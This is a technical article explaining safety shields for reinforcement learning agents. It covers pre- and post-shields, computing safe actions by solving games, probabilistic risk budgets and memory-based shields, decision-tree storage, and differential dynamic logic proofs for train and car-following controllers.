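# Shielding reinforcement learning agents with safe policies computed from observable state

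## How a shield works with a reinforcement learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a program that restricts or replaces an agent's actions so that a stated safety property holds, both during learning and after deployment. The shield ignores the agent's task and only blocks actions that could lead to harm. Engineers compute it beforehand from a precise statement of what must never happen and a model of how the environment can behave.

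### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, whose state is everything about it that matters for what comes next. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation, in the simplest case the whole state $s_t$, and picks an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, usually with some randomness, and returns a number, the reward $r_{t+1}$. The agent picks actions by a rule called a policy. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of future rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. To find out which actions bring high rewards, the agent has to try some whose outcome it cannot yet predict. Much of the danger comes from this process, called exploration.

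One example is a car that follows another in a single lane, which *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) models in detail. The agent controls the rear car and can brake, idle (hold the present speed) or accelerate. It chooses an action once per control period, which lasts at most $T$ seconds, and keeps to that action until its next choice. The front car may change its acceleration at any moment and may brake as hard as its brakes allow. The agent earns reward for making good progress, but the cars must never collide.

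### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

A large negative reward for every collision cannot keep the car safe during training, because the agent learns from the penalty only by colliding. After training, the agent takes the actions it estimates to be best, and those estimates may be badly wrong in states it seldom or never visited. This happened to a neural network that Prebet and colleagues trained in a highway simulator. The simulated front cars hardly ever made an emergency stop, so the network did not learn to allow for one. It crashed in nearly every trial in which the front car braked hard, although braking in time would have prevented those crashes.

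In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated car to drive round a block, penalizing and restarting it each time it hit a wall. Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. A larger penalty does not solve the problem either. In a small grid world, their agent with large penalties for unsafe moves never earned as much reward as a shielded agent.

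Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a hand-written reward may omit some detail that the agent then exploits, and that even a correct reward does not protect a policy in states unlike those it was trained on. They see one advantage in penalties, which need no model of the environment and so are attractive where failures do little damage. A shield needs such a model, and its guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

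### Safety properties and the need to look ahead

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. More precisely, any sequence of events that violates the property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. The requirement that the cars never collide is a safety property because nothing that happens later undoes a crash. Safety properties can also involve timing, such as a requirement that a valve, once open, stays open for three seconds. The requirement that the car eventually reach its exit is not a safety property, because the car might still arrive after any finite delay. It is a liveness property, which is harder to enforce because a shield that steps in to bring about the good event may do so too early, when the agent would have managed it alone.

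If the state includes the clock's reading, every state that breaks a timed rule can be marked as unsafe. The rule then requires only that the agent never enter an unsafe state.

A shield has to act before a collision becomes unavoidable, so testing for a collision at each step is not enough. Suppose both cars travel at motorway speed with a few metres between them. They have not collided, but if the front car brakes hard, the rear car will hit it whatever the agent does. The agent could only have prevented the crash earlier, when it was letting the gap shrink. The control period makes this worse because an agent that chooses to accelerate may have to wait up to $T$ seconds before it can brake, and it then brakes from a higher speed.

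Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. Up to 2 litres can flow in per second, and there may be no outflow. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, so opening it at 94 litres could add 6 litres and bring the level to 100. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening at any level above 93 litres, even though 94 litres is still within the limit.

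An action is therefore safe if, after taking it, the agent can still avoid every unsafe state, whatever the modelled environment does. The safe region is the set of states from which the agent can do so forever, and every safe action keeps the agent in that region. For the car behind, full braking is safe everywhere in the region, so it can serve as a fallback when other actions fail.

### One decision with a pre-shield

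A pre-shield acts before the agent chooses. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a function $\sigma_{pre}: S \to 2^A$, which takes a state and returns a set of allowed actions. Suppose the gap to the front car is small enough that accelerating is unsafe, but idling is still safe. A translation step first reduces the agent's observation to the quantities in the shield's model, here the positions and speeds of the two cars. The shield then returns the set {brake, idle}, usually as an action mask, which marks each action as allowed or not. The agent picks one of the allowed actions, and the car carries it out.

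If the policy had given brake a probability of 10 percent, idle 30 percent and accelerate 60 percent, the mask would remove accelerate and rescale brake to 25 percent and idle to 75 percent. The agent would then choose between those two. The car performs the action the agent chooses, so it is clear which action earned the reward.

The price is that the learning algorithm must accept a mask. Two common ones, proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-networks, have versions that do, as the overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes. The mask also has to enter the learning rule. A Q-network estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and corrects each estimate by the error

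$$r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. With a mask, the maximum must run over the safe actions of $s'$ only. Otherwise the agent would count on future rewards from actions that the shield will never let it take.

### One decision with a post-shield

A post-shield acts after the agent has chosen an action. It is a function $\sigma_{post}: S \times A \to A$ that takes the state and the proposed action and returns a single action. In the situation above, the shield leaves a proposal to idle unchanged, but it replaces a proposal to accelerate with a safe action, which the car then performs.

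The designer chooses which action the shield substitutes. The simplest choice is the fixed fallback action, which for the car is braking. Pranger and Könighofer also allow the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest estimated value, which disturbs the learned policy least. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of actions instead of a single one, and the shield executes the first safe action in the ranking. With the probabilities above, a shield using a ranking would select idle, while one using the fixed fallback would brake fully when it didn't need to. When the controls are continuous, the designer can also pick the safe action closest to the proposed one.

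A post-shield is easier to attach than a pre-shield. It works on a policy that has already been trained, and the agent needs no information about the shield. However, it complicates training if the agent is still learning, because the executed action may differ from the one the agent proposed.

### Which action should get the reward

Suppose the agent proposes to accelerate, the shield brakes instead, and the environment returns a reward. Because the reward results from braking, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* ties it to the shield's action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same advice for the critic, the part of an agent that estimates how good actions are. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options for what the agent learns about accelerating. It can record a punishment for the rejected action, and so learn that the action is unsafe without ever performing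 it. Or it can record the reward it received for that action, in which case unsafe proposals may remain in the final policy and the shield will keep correcting them. The shield has to stay in place after training under both options, because even the punishment does not guarantee that the agent gives up all its unsafe proposals.

Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways of recording such a step, on a simulated quadrotor that had to hold its position, with results averaged over five learning algorithms:

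| What the agent learns from | Result |
|---|---|
| Proposed action, with the reward received | Much worse when the shield used the closest safe action than when it used a random safe one |
| Proposed action, with the reward minus a penalty for the correction | Highest reward and fewest corrections |
| Executed action, with the reward received | Helped when the shield used the closest safe action, hurt when it used a random safe one |
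| Both the penalised proposal and the executed action | Same pattern as for the executed action alone |

Training on the executed action performs poorly, even though it is the only accurate record of what happened. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this is because some algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation, assume that their training data come from their own current policy. An action chosen by the shield breaks this assumption, and a random substitute breaks it more than one close to the agent's choice.

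A penalty does not always help either. In one of the grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues, the only agent to find the best path was one that submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalties. A penalty may teach an agent to stay away from the edge of the safe region, which would help a hovering quadrotor but hurt when the shortest path runs along that edge. In *RECREG* (2026), the system learns its estimate of the safe set during training. Early on, such a shield lets some unsafe actions through, and the agent can get stuck proposing them for their high reward. Crediting the reward to the proposed action does not fix this, so the method changes the learning rule. How best to credit a corrected action remains an open question.

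Shields tend to speed up learning because the agent has fewer actions to try and spends no time on crashes. In the video game Seaquest, however, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues prevented every violation without changing the agent's score. An agent that never sees an unsafe state may also miss something useful about its environment. A learning algorithm that converges without a shield is guaranteed to converge with one if the shield's rule for restricting or replacing actions does not change over time, because the shield and environment together are then just another environment to the agent.

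### Where shields come from

The idea of a separate program that forbids actions is older than its use in machine learning. In the supervisory control theory that Peter Ramadge and Walter Wonham published in 1987, a supervisor monitors a system's events and disables some of them to keep the system within its specification. The supervisor can forbid events but cannot force them, much as a pre-shield removes some actions and lets the agent choose from the rest.

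The word "shield" comes from *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015), which proposed shields for hardware. Its example is a controller, too complex to verify as a whole, for the traffic lights on a highway and a farm road. The controller must follow three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both. A circuit that kept both lights red forever would obey all three rules but be useless. *Shield Synthesis* therefore requires both correctness and minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes the controller's output only when it must, and then as little as possible. The shield must also act immediately, because it can't halt the traffic lights or wait to see what comes next.

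Two papers at the same 2018 conference applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Alshiekh and colleagues built on the hardware work and computed their shields from a finite model of the environment. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* started from continuous motion and differential dynamic logic, a logic for proving properties of systems that mix decisions with physics. Their method, justified speculative control, restricts the agent to actions that the proof covers as long as the observed motion agrees with the verified model. When the motion departs from the model, the proof no longer applies and the agent may try anything.

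Fulton and Platzer tested this on one car following another, where the agent could brake, accelerate or hold the relative speed. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. The ordinary policy crashed from 10,492 of them and the restricted one from none. However, the restricted policy fell too far behind the front car from 12,375 states and followed it steadily from only 473, compared with 72 for the ordinary policy. Fulton and Platzer write that their method fell behind less often, but their table shows the opposite. The restriction prevented crashes from the start, but the agent still had to learn most of how to follow the front car.

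Shields have spread slowly since then. Pranger and Könighofer attribute this to a lack of tools that connect with ordinary training software and to the effort of writing a model.

To build a shield for the car behind, a designer must determine which of the car's three actions are safe at a given gap and given speeds, what the car must be able to observe to identify them, and how to prove that the answers hold for journeys of any length. The car can measure a distance, but perhaps not how hard the driver in front is braking. The safe actions are easiest to determine when the number of states is finite, because a computer can then work through all of them.

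## Computing the safe actions of each state

A safe-action policy is a function $\sigma: S \to 2^A$ that maps each state to its set of safe actions. Pre-shields and post-shields both use this function. If the model has finitely many states, a program can compute $\sigma$ in advance by working backwards from the unsafe states.

### A game against the environment

For an absolute guarantee of safety, the designer removes the probabilities from the model and keeps only the possible outcomes. This turns the model into a two-player game. In state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$, the environment then picks an outcome $e$ that the model permits, and the game moves to state $\delta(s,a,e)$. The agent wins if the game never reaches the set $U$ of unsafe states.

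The calculation treats the environment as an opponent, as if other drivers were trying to cause a crash. A strategy that keeps the agent safe against such an opponent also works against every milder behaviour in the model. The designer therefore does not need to estimate how likely each outcome is, which helps because, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out, there may be too little data to do so. However, a rare event restricts the agent as much as a common one.

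A program solves the game by growing a set $D$, which starts as the set of unsafe states. In each round it adds every state in which each of the agent's actions has some outcome that leads into $D$:

$$D_0 = U, \qquad D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every } a \in A(s) \text{ there is an } e \text{ with } \delta(s,a,e) \in D_k \,\}.$$

The program stops when a round adds nothing, which must happen eventually because there are only finitely many states. The states it has added are dangerous: no crash has happened yet, but the environment can force one. The states outside $D$ form the safe region $W$, which game theorists call the winning region. The safe actions of a state in $W$ are those that keep the agent in $W$ whatever the environment does:

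$$\sigma(s) = \{\, a \in A(s) : \delta(s,a,e) \in W \text{ for every } e \,\}.$$

The running time grows linearly with the size of the game. Rules about timing make the game larger because the state must also record how far each timed rule has progressed. In the water-tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues, the state includes both the water level and how recently the valve moved, and the game has 602 states.

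### A car approaching a queue

Suppose the car behind is approaching the end of a traffic jam. The gap $g$ to the last car in the queue runs from 1 to 7 cells of road, where 7 stands for every gap of 7 or more. The speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. Braking lowers the speed by 1, idling keeps it and accelerating raises it by 1, within those limits. Meanwhile the last car in the queue either stands still or rolls forward one cell. If $v'$ is the new speed and $f$ is the front car's move (0 or 1), the new gap is

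$$g' = g - v' + f,$$

and a gap of 0 or less is a crash. This gives a grid of 28 states, plus the crash.

In the first round, the program adds the three states where even braking can end in a crash. At gap 1 and speed 2, braking lowers the speed to 1, and the gap closes to 0 if the front car stands still. At speed 3, the gap can also close from 1 or 2, because the car still covers two cells in the step when it brakes.

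The second round adds one more, gap 3 at speed 3. Braking there can lead to gap 1 at speed 2, which is now in $D$, and idling can cause a crash at once. The third round adds nothing. From gap 4 at speed 3, for example, the car can slow to speed 2 with a gap of 2, then to speed 1 with a gap of 1, and then stop. The safe region therefore contains 24 of the 28 states, with these safe actions:

| Speed | Gap 1 | Gap 2 or 3 | Gap 4 to 6 | Gap 7 or more |
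|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | brake, idle | all | all | all |
| 1 | brake | brake, idle | all | all |
| 2 | none (dangerous) | brake | brake, idle | all |
| 3 | none (dangerous) | none (dangerous) | brake | all |

At gap 6 and speed 3, idling leaves a gap of at least 3, so a shield that checked only the next step for a crash would allow it. The table allows only braking, because gap 3 at speed 3 is already dangerous. From there, the rear car can still stop in time if the front car rolls forward during the first step, but it cannot avoid a crash if the front car stands still for two steps.

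### Why no safe shield can allow more

Every state in the safe region has at least one safe action. If a state had none, each of its actions would have an outcome in $D$, and the program would have added the state to $D$ before stopping. A shield that follows $\sigma$ can therefore always offer an action, and every action it offers keeps the agent in the safe region.

The function $\sigma$ is also the most permissive shield for its model, meaning that any shield that allows a further action in the safe region loses the guarantee. A blocked action has at least one outcome in $D$. From a state that joined $D$ in round $k$, the environment can force the game into a state from an earlier round, and so reach an unsafe state within $k$ steps regardless of the shield's later decisions. Alshiekh and colleagues extend the argument to random environments by constructing one that fits the model and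 gives every permitted outcome positive probability. In that environment, the blocked action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards.

Whether a shield is the most permissive one possible depends on the model. If the last car in a real queue never stood still for two steps in a row, gap 3 at speed 3 would be harmless, and the shield would be blocking moves into it unnecessarily. The opposite error is worse, because a model that leaves out a possible outcome makes the shield allow unsafe actions. In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins automatically as soon as the environment does something outside the model, so the proof doesn't guarantee safety from that moment on.

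The main practical obstacle is the number of states. A designer can reduce it by leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety. In Pac-Man, the coins can be left out because they don't affect whether a ghost catches the player. Each coin is either there or eaten, so leaving out $n$ coins divides the number of states by $2^n$. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) used models of Pac-Man and of a warehouse robot that were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* puts the limit of current methods at billions of states. The ready-made tool of Pranger and Könighofer lists every state individually, so it handles only small models.

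### Allowing a small risk

Sometimes no action is absolutely safe, or the only safe ones are useless. For example, a drone in gusty wind may have to stay so far from buildings that it cannot deliver anything. In such cases, the designer can keep the probabilities in the model and accept a small risk. The model becomes a Markov decision process, in which $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the system from state $s$ to state $s'$.

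Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps that any policy can achieve from $s$. It equals 1 if $s$ is unsafe. For all other states, $x_0(s) = 0$ and

$$x_h(s) = \min_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, x_{h-1}(s').$$

The sum on the right is the risk of action $a$, which is the chance of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps if the agent takes $a$ now and the safest actions afterwards. An action is safe if its risk is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. A program computes these values by starting at $h = 0$ and working upwards. Its running time is proportional to the horizon and to the numbers of states and actions.

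In the queue, suppose the front car stands still with probability 0.1 at each step. The rear car is at gap 5 and speed 2, where the absolute shield forbids accelerating. If it accelerates anyway, it reaches speed 3 with a gap of 3 (probability 0.9) or 2 (probability 0.1). From gap 3 it crashes only if the front car then stands still twice in a row, which has probability 0.01. From gap 2 the probability is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. The risk of accelerating is therefore

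$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.19 = 0.028,$$

and a shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows it.

Such a shield can lead the agent to states with no safe action. At gap 2 and speed 3, even braking carries a risk of 0.19, far above the threshold. The usual remedy is to allow only the least risky action in these states. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead allows any action whose risk is close enough to the lowest.

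The horizon $h$ is normally finite, for instance the length of a mission or the life of a battery. Over unlimited time, an event with a small but constant probability at each step will almost surely happen, so a shield that looked ahead forever would be nearly as strict as an absolute one. With an unlimited horizon, the program has to repeat the recursion until the values converge. Because the values start at 0 and rise, stopping early underestimates the risk, so safe implementations also compute an upper bound.

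A model can also combine known probabilities with an adversary. Pranger and Könighofer's tool accepts games in which slipping on the ground has a known probability and another agent moves adversarially. The risk of an action is then the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can achieve against the worst opponent.

Allowing a little risk can make a large difference to how well an agent performs its task. In a simulated delivery in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wind had a 5 percent chance of displacing a drone at each step, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. With a threshold of 0, which allowed no risk, the drone had to fly around a building. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it could pass between the buildings, a little further from the walls than the unshielded drone. The drones allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone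 and the drone allowed none.

The first probabilistic shield, by Jansen and colleagues, used a relative threshold instead. It allows action $a$ if $\delta$ times its risk is no more than the risk of the safest action, where $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1 and higher values are stricter. This rule always leaves at least one action. But in states where some action has zero risk, it blocks every action with any risk. In the queue, it would forbid accelerating at gap 5 and speed 2 for every $\delta$ above 0.

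### How small risks add up

The absolute shield keeps the whole run safe by checking each step separately, but this is not enough when the threshold is positive. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows this with an agent that has two actions, A and B. The probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 0.1, and a policy meets this bound if it takes B at most once. When the agent considers B, the shield checks whether the bound can still be met from that step on. It can if the agent takes only A afterwards, so the shield allows B. The same check passes at every later step, so the shield allows the agent to take B all four times and break the bound. If each B led to a bad state with probability 0.1, for example, the total probability would be $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$.

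The car in the queue has the same problem. Accelerating at gap 5 and speed 2 carries a 0.028 risk of crashing each time, so a car that does so on thirty separate occasions will crash with a probability of about 0.57.

Forbidding B altogether would work in this example, but in other models the same rule blocks every action even though safe policies exist. The shield could instead record whether the agent has already taken B. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* considers this option but favors a shield without memory, because one with memory is hard to compute and restricts the agent for past risks that did no harm. That choice is defensible if the designer cares about the danger from the present moment on, but it doesn't help a designer who has promised a regulator that no more than one journey in a thousand will end in a crash.

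*RECREG* bounds the total risk by giving each step $t$ its own budget $\varepsilon_t$. If the budgets add up to at most $\varepsilon$, and a backup policy meets the bound $\varepsilon$ from every initial state, the probability of ever breaking the rule is at most $\varepsilon$. The budgets have to shrink towards zero over a long run, so an agent that needs to take a risk late in the run may be unable to.

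### Carrying the risk budget in the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent decide when to spend its budget. They add a number $q$ to each state, the highest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur from there on. It starts at the overall bound $p$. At every step the agent chooses an action $a$ and also assigns a new budget $\alpha(s')$ to each state that might come next. The shield accepts the choice if

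$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, \alpha(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s') \text{ for every } s',$$

where $\beta(s')$ is a slight overestimate of the lowest achievable risk from $s'$, and equals 1 if $s'$ is unsafe. The first condition stops the agent from handing out more risk than it has. The second ensures that it can keep within the budget it assigns. If the agent randomizes between actions, the first condition has to hold only on average over them.

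In the two-action example, the agent starts with an allowed risk of $q = 0.1$. If B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1, choosing B uses up the allowed risk, since $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times \alpha \le 0.1$ forces $\alpha = 0$. The agent can then choose only A. If the agent chooses A first, it keeps the full 0.1 for later.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses actions using only the current state and budget meets the overall bound, both during and after training. They also prove that, if $\beta$ is exact, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best safe policy for the original problem. In their tests, on models with 81 to more than 100,000 states, the agent stayed within its bound throughout training and earned more reward than two standard methods that learn to satisfy a constraint without a shield.

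The main drawback is slower learning. The state now contains a real number, and each action comes with a list of budgets, so the agent has more to explore. It learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent in most tests, and much more slowly in a task where the direct route was too risky and it had to find a bridge. The policy must also output budgets, so the shield cannot simply be attached to a finished policy. The method also requires knowing the probabilities that affect safety. *ProSh* (2025) uses a similar budget without a known model, but its guarantees are only approximate and hold in expectation.

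### What a shield with memory can guarantee

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, looked for a shield that works with any policy, including one that takes no account of budgets. They proved that for every risk bound strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can both keep every policy within the bound and let every safe policy run unchanged. When the bound is 0, the absolute shield guarantees both.

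The proof uses a system in which a coin toss leads to the left or the right room. Each room has a harmless action and one that certainly leads to a bad state, and a policy is safe if its probability of reaching a bad state is at most 0.5. A policy that takes the bad action in only one room is therefore safe, but one that takes it in both is not. If the agent proposes the bad action in the left room, whether the shield should block it depends on what the agent would have done in the right room. The shield observes only the current run, so it can't determine this and must either block a safe policy or risk allowing the unsafe one.

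The budget method avoids this difficulty because the agent has to divide its budget between the two rooms before the coin lands.

A shield without that information must make an assumption about the paths the system did not take. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there, and a pessimistic one, which assumes the worst. In one of their examples, the probability of a bad state is between 0.1 and 0.271, depending on the policy, and the bound is 0.2. The agent proposes to toss a fair coin between a risky and a safe first action, which adds 0.045 to the lowest achievable risk. The optimistic shield allows the proposal because the risk can rise by up to 0.1 above its minimum without exceeding the bound. The pessimistic shield starts from 0.271 and requires the agent to have reduced the risk by at least 0.071. It blocks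 the proposal, which reduces the worst case by only 0.0405.

The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can allow unsafe ones. The pessimistic shield always enforces the safety bound, but in experiments it was about as strict as an absolute shield.

A better compromise is to decide in advance which risks to allow, for instance allowing the bad action in the left room but never in the right. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. To get close to a saturated shield, they start with one that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of situations and proposed actions. They add each entry as an exception if the worst policy that the shield would then allow still meets the bound. The order of the log matters because a useless exception early on may use up risk that a useful one needs later.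 The shield can also collect its own log while it runs, but it may add exceptions only between episodes. Updating it at every step would allow unsafe policies, even though each version of the shield is safe.

In two of the tests, the agent pursued reward without regard to safety. Without a shield, it reached a bad state with probability 0.479 in a power-management task and 0.912 in a drone delivery task.

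| Shield | Power management, bound 0.01: risk | Share of choices allowed | Drone delivery, bound 0.2: risk | Share of choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0 | 77.1% | 0 | 16.0% |
| Threshold at each step | 0.479 | 100% | 0.139 | 91.5% |
| Built from a log | 0.010 | 79.2% | 0.200 | 74.3% |
| Built while running | 0.010 | 79.0% | 0.197 | 73.3% |

The shield with a threshold at each step did well in the drone task, but in the other task it blocked nothing and the risk was 48 times the bound. The two constructed shields kept the risk within the bound in both tasks. In the drone task, they used nearly all the permitted risk and allowed more than four times as many choices as the absolute shield.

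Shields built while running need more memory and time than absolute shields. On a smaller drone model with 1,859 states, the absolute shield took 1.7 megabytes and answered about 2,700 queries per second. The shield built while running took 432 megabytes and answered about 700 queries per second, which is still fast enough for a car that decides a few times per second. The need for data may be a bigger obstacle, as most of the shields built while running took around 40,000 construction steps to come close to their final permissiveness.

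### Storing the result as a table or a tree

The simplest way to store $\sigma$ is a table with one entry per state, which the shield looks up at each decision. For a probabilistic shield, the table can hold the risk of every action instead of a yes or no, so the designer can change the threshold later without recomputing the risks. Looking up an entry is fast, but an engineer can't tell from a table with thousands of entries why the shield blocks an action.

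A decision tree can be much smaller than a table. Each branching point is a yes-or-no question about the state, and each leaf contains a result. The table for the queue reduces to three questions about the gap. A new speed of 3 requires a gap of at least 7, a speed of 2 requires at least 4, and a speed of 1 requires at least 2. Stopping is always safe, but if the car cannot reach any permitted speed in one step, the state is dangerous.

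Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute such trees in layers. A top tree sorts states into four classes: those where every action is safe, those where only some are, dangerous ones and unsafe ones. For a leaf where the shield has to intervene, a second tree gives the allowed actions. If a user asks why a particular action is unsafe, the program displays the most likely sequences of events that lead from it to a violation. Rieder and colleagues tested this on a simulated highway where the car had to stay 20 metres from others and could take no risk:

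| Highway model | Table entries | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the top tree | Average nodes in a second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

For the largest model, computing the shield took 50 seconds and computing the top tree took another 17. The trees classify every state correctly, so replacing the table with a tree does not weaken the guarantee.

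How small a decision tree can be depends on which conditions it can test. Rieder and colleagues supplied useful quantities by hand, such as the distance that would remain if the car accelerated now. The tree for three lanes and variable speed stayed fairly large because of special cases in which the car can escape into the right-hand lane and brake there. A condition written for those cases would shrink the tree considerably, but coming up with it requires knowledge of driving. A shield for a real car also needs conditions on gap and speed, since both vary continuously and no table could list every state.

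## Which continuous controls are safe

A real car can choose any acceleration between its hardest braking and full engine power. The designer derives a formula from the equations of motion to find out which of these are safe. The formula takes the current positions and speeds and a proposed acceleration. If it is true, the car can hold that acceleration for a whole control period and still avoid a collision afterwards.

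To prove such a formula correct, the designer needs a language that can describe both the controller's decisions and the motion between them, such as differential dynamic logic (dL).

### Programs with differential equations

dL describes a system as a hybrid program, which resembles an ordinary program except that some of its statements are differential equations. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, introduce it with a train that must stop by a point $e$ on the track. The train has position $x$ and speed $v$. At least once every $T$ seconds it chooses between braking at rate $b$ and accelerating at rate $A$. Hybrid programs need only seven kinds of statement:

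| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| $x := \theta$ | Sets $x$ to the value of the expression $\theta$ |
| $x := *$ | Sets $x$ to any real number |
| $?Q$ | Continues if $Q$ is true, otherwise abandons the run |
| $x' = f(x) \;\&\; Q$ | Lets $x$ follow the differential equation for any length of time during which $Q$ stays true |
| $\alpha ; \beta$ | Runs $\alpha$, then $\beta$ |
| $\alpha \cup \beta$ | Runs either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ |
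| $\alpha^*$ | Repeats $\alpha$ any number of times, including zero |

Several of these statements leave something unspecified, such as a value, a duration or a branch. A safety proof has to cover every possible choice, just as the safe actions of a finite model have to work for every outcome the environment could produce.

The train's controller and its motion are two short programs:

$$\text{Ctrl} \equiv (a := -b) \;\cup\; \left(?\left(x + vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \tfrac{(v+AT)^2}{2b} \le e\right);\; a := A\right)$$

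$$\text{Plant} \equiv t := 0;\; \{x' = v,\; v' = a,\; t' = 1 \;\&\; t \le T \wedge v \ge 0\}$$

In the plant, the position changes at rate $v$ and the speed at rate $a$, and $t$ is a clock. The conditions after the & sign end the motion within $T$ seconds and keep the train from rolling backwards.

The controller may always brake, but it may accelerate only if the train could still stop before $e$ after accelerating for a full control period $T$. In that period, a train with initial speed $v$ and acceleration $A$ covers $vT + \frac{1}{2}AT^2$ and reaches speed $v + AT$. Braking at rate $b$, it then needs another $(v+AT)^2/2b$ to stop, so $e$ must be at least the sum of these two distances ahead. For example, a train at 20 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s², accelerates at 0.5 m/s² and decides once per second needs 200 metres to stop if it brakes now, and may accelerate only if $e$ is at least 230.4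 metres ahead.

The claim that the train is safe has the form

$$\text{Init} \rightarrow [(\text{Ctrl};\, \text{Plant})^*]\, \text{Safe}.$$

The formula $[\alpha]P$ means that $P$ is true after every possible run of $\alpha$. The whole line therefore means that if the train starts in a state satisfying Init, it is safe no matter how many times the controller decides and the train moves. Safe stands for $x \le e$. Init requires the constants to be positive and $x + v^2/2b \le e$, so that the train can stop in time if it brakes at once. A run may end at any moment of the motion, so the claim also covers the time between decisions.

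### Control envelopes and invariants

The train's controller deliberately leaves open whether the train accelerates when the test succeeds. Such a description of all permitted controls is called a control envelope. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* that proving a whole envelope safe lets engineers later choose controls from it that suit a second goal, such as saving fuel, without a new safety proof. In reinforcement learning, the agent chooses among the permitted controls, and the shield only has to evaluate the test.

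An envelope must leave the controller at least one option in every state of the safe region. The formula $[\alpha]P$ alone does not ensure this, because runs that fail a test don't count. A controller whose tests always failed would satisfy the formula without ever moving the train. The braking branch avoids this problem because it has no test.

To prove the claim for any number of repetitions, one looks for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, implies safety and survives one round of control and motion. For the train, Init itself will do. The quantity $x + v^2/2b$ is the train's stopping position, the point where it would come to rest if it braked from now on. Its rate of change during the motion is

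$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(x + \frac{v^2}{2b}\right) = v + \frac{va}{b} = v\left(1 + \frac{a}{b}\right).$$

When the train brakes, $a = -b$ and the stopping position does not move, so it stays at or before $e$. When the train accelerates, the stopping position moves forward by at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{A}{b}\right)\left(vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2\right),$$

which is exactly the room that the test reserves. The invariant therefore survives both choices. It also implies safety, since the train is never beyond its own stopping position.

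### A car behind another car

Unlike the train, a car has a moving point that it must not pass, and it can choose from a range of accelerations. Prebet and colleagues model this choice by assigning the acceleration any value and then testing that it lies within the range. The front and rear cars both choose their accelerations this way, but the rear car brakes if its choice fails a further safety test.

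Let $x_r$ and $v_r$ be the position and speed of the rear car, and $x_f$ and $v_f$ those of the front car. Positions refer to the centres of the cars. Both cars have length $L$, so there is no collision as long as the gap $g = x_f - x_r$ is at least $L$. The rear car can count on braking at rate $b$, although its brakes may sometimes do better. The front car never brakes harder than $B$, and $b$ is at most $B$. (In the paper the braking constants are negative numbers; here they are positive.)

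These constants are illustrative. Both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and are 5 metres long. The rear car decides at least once per second and can always brake at 5 m/s², while the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s².

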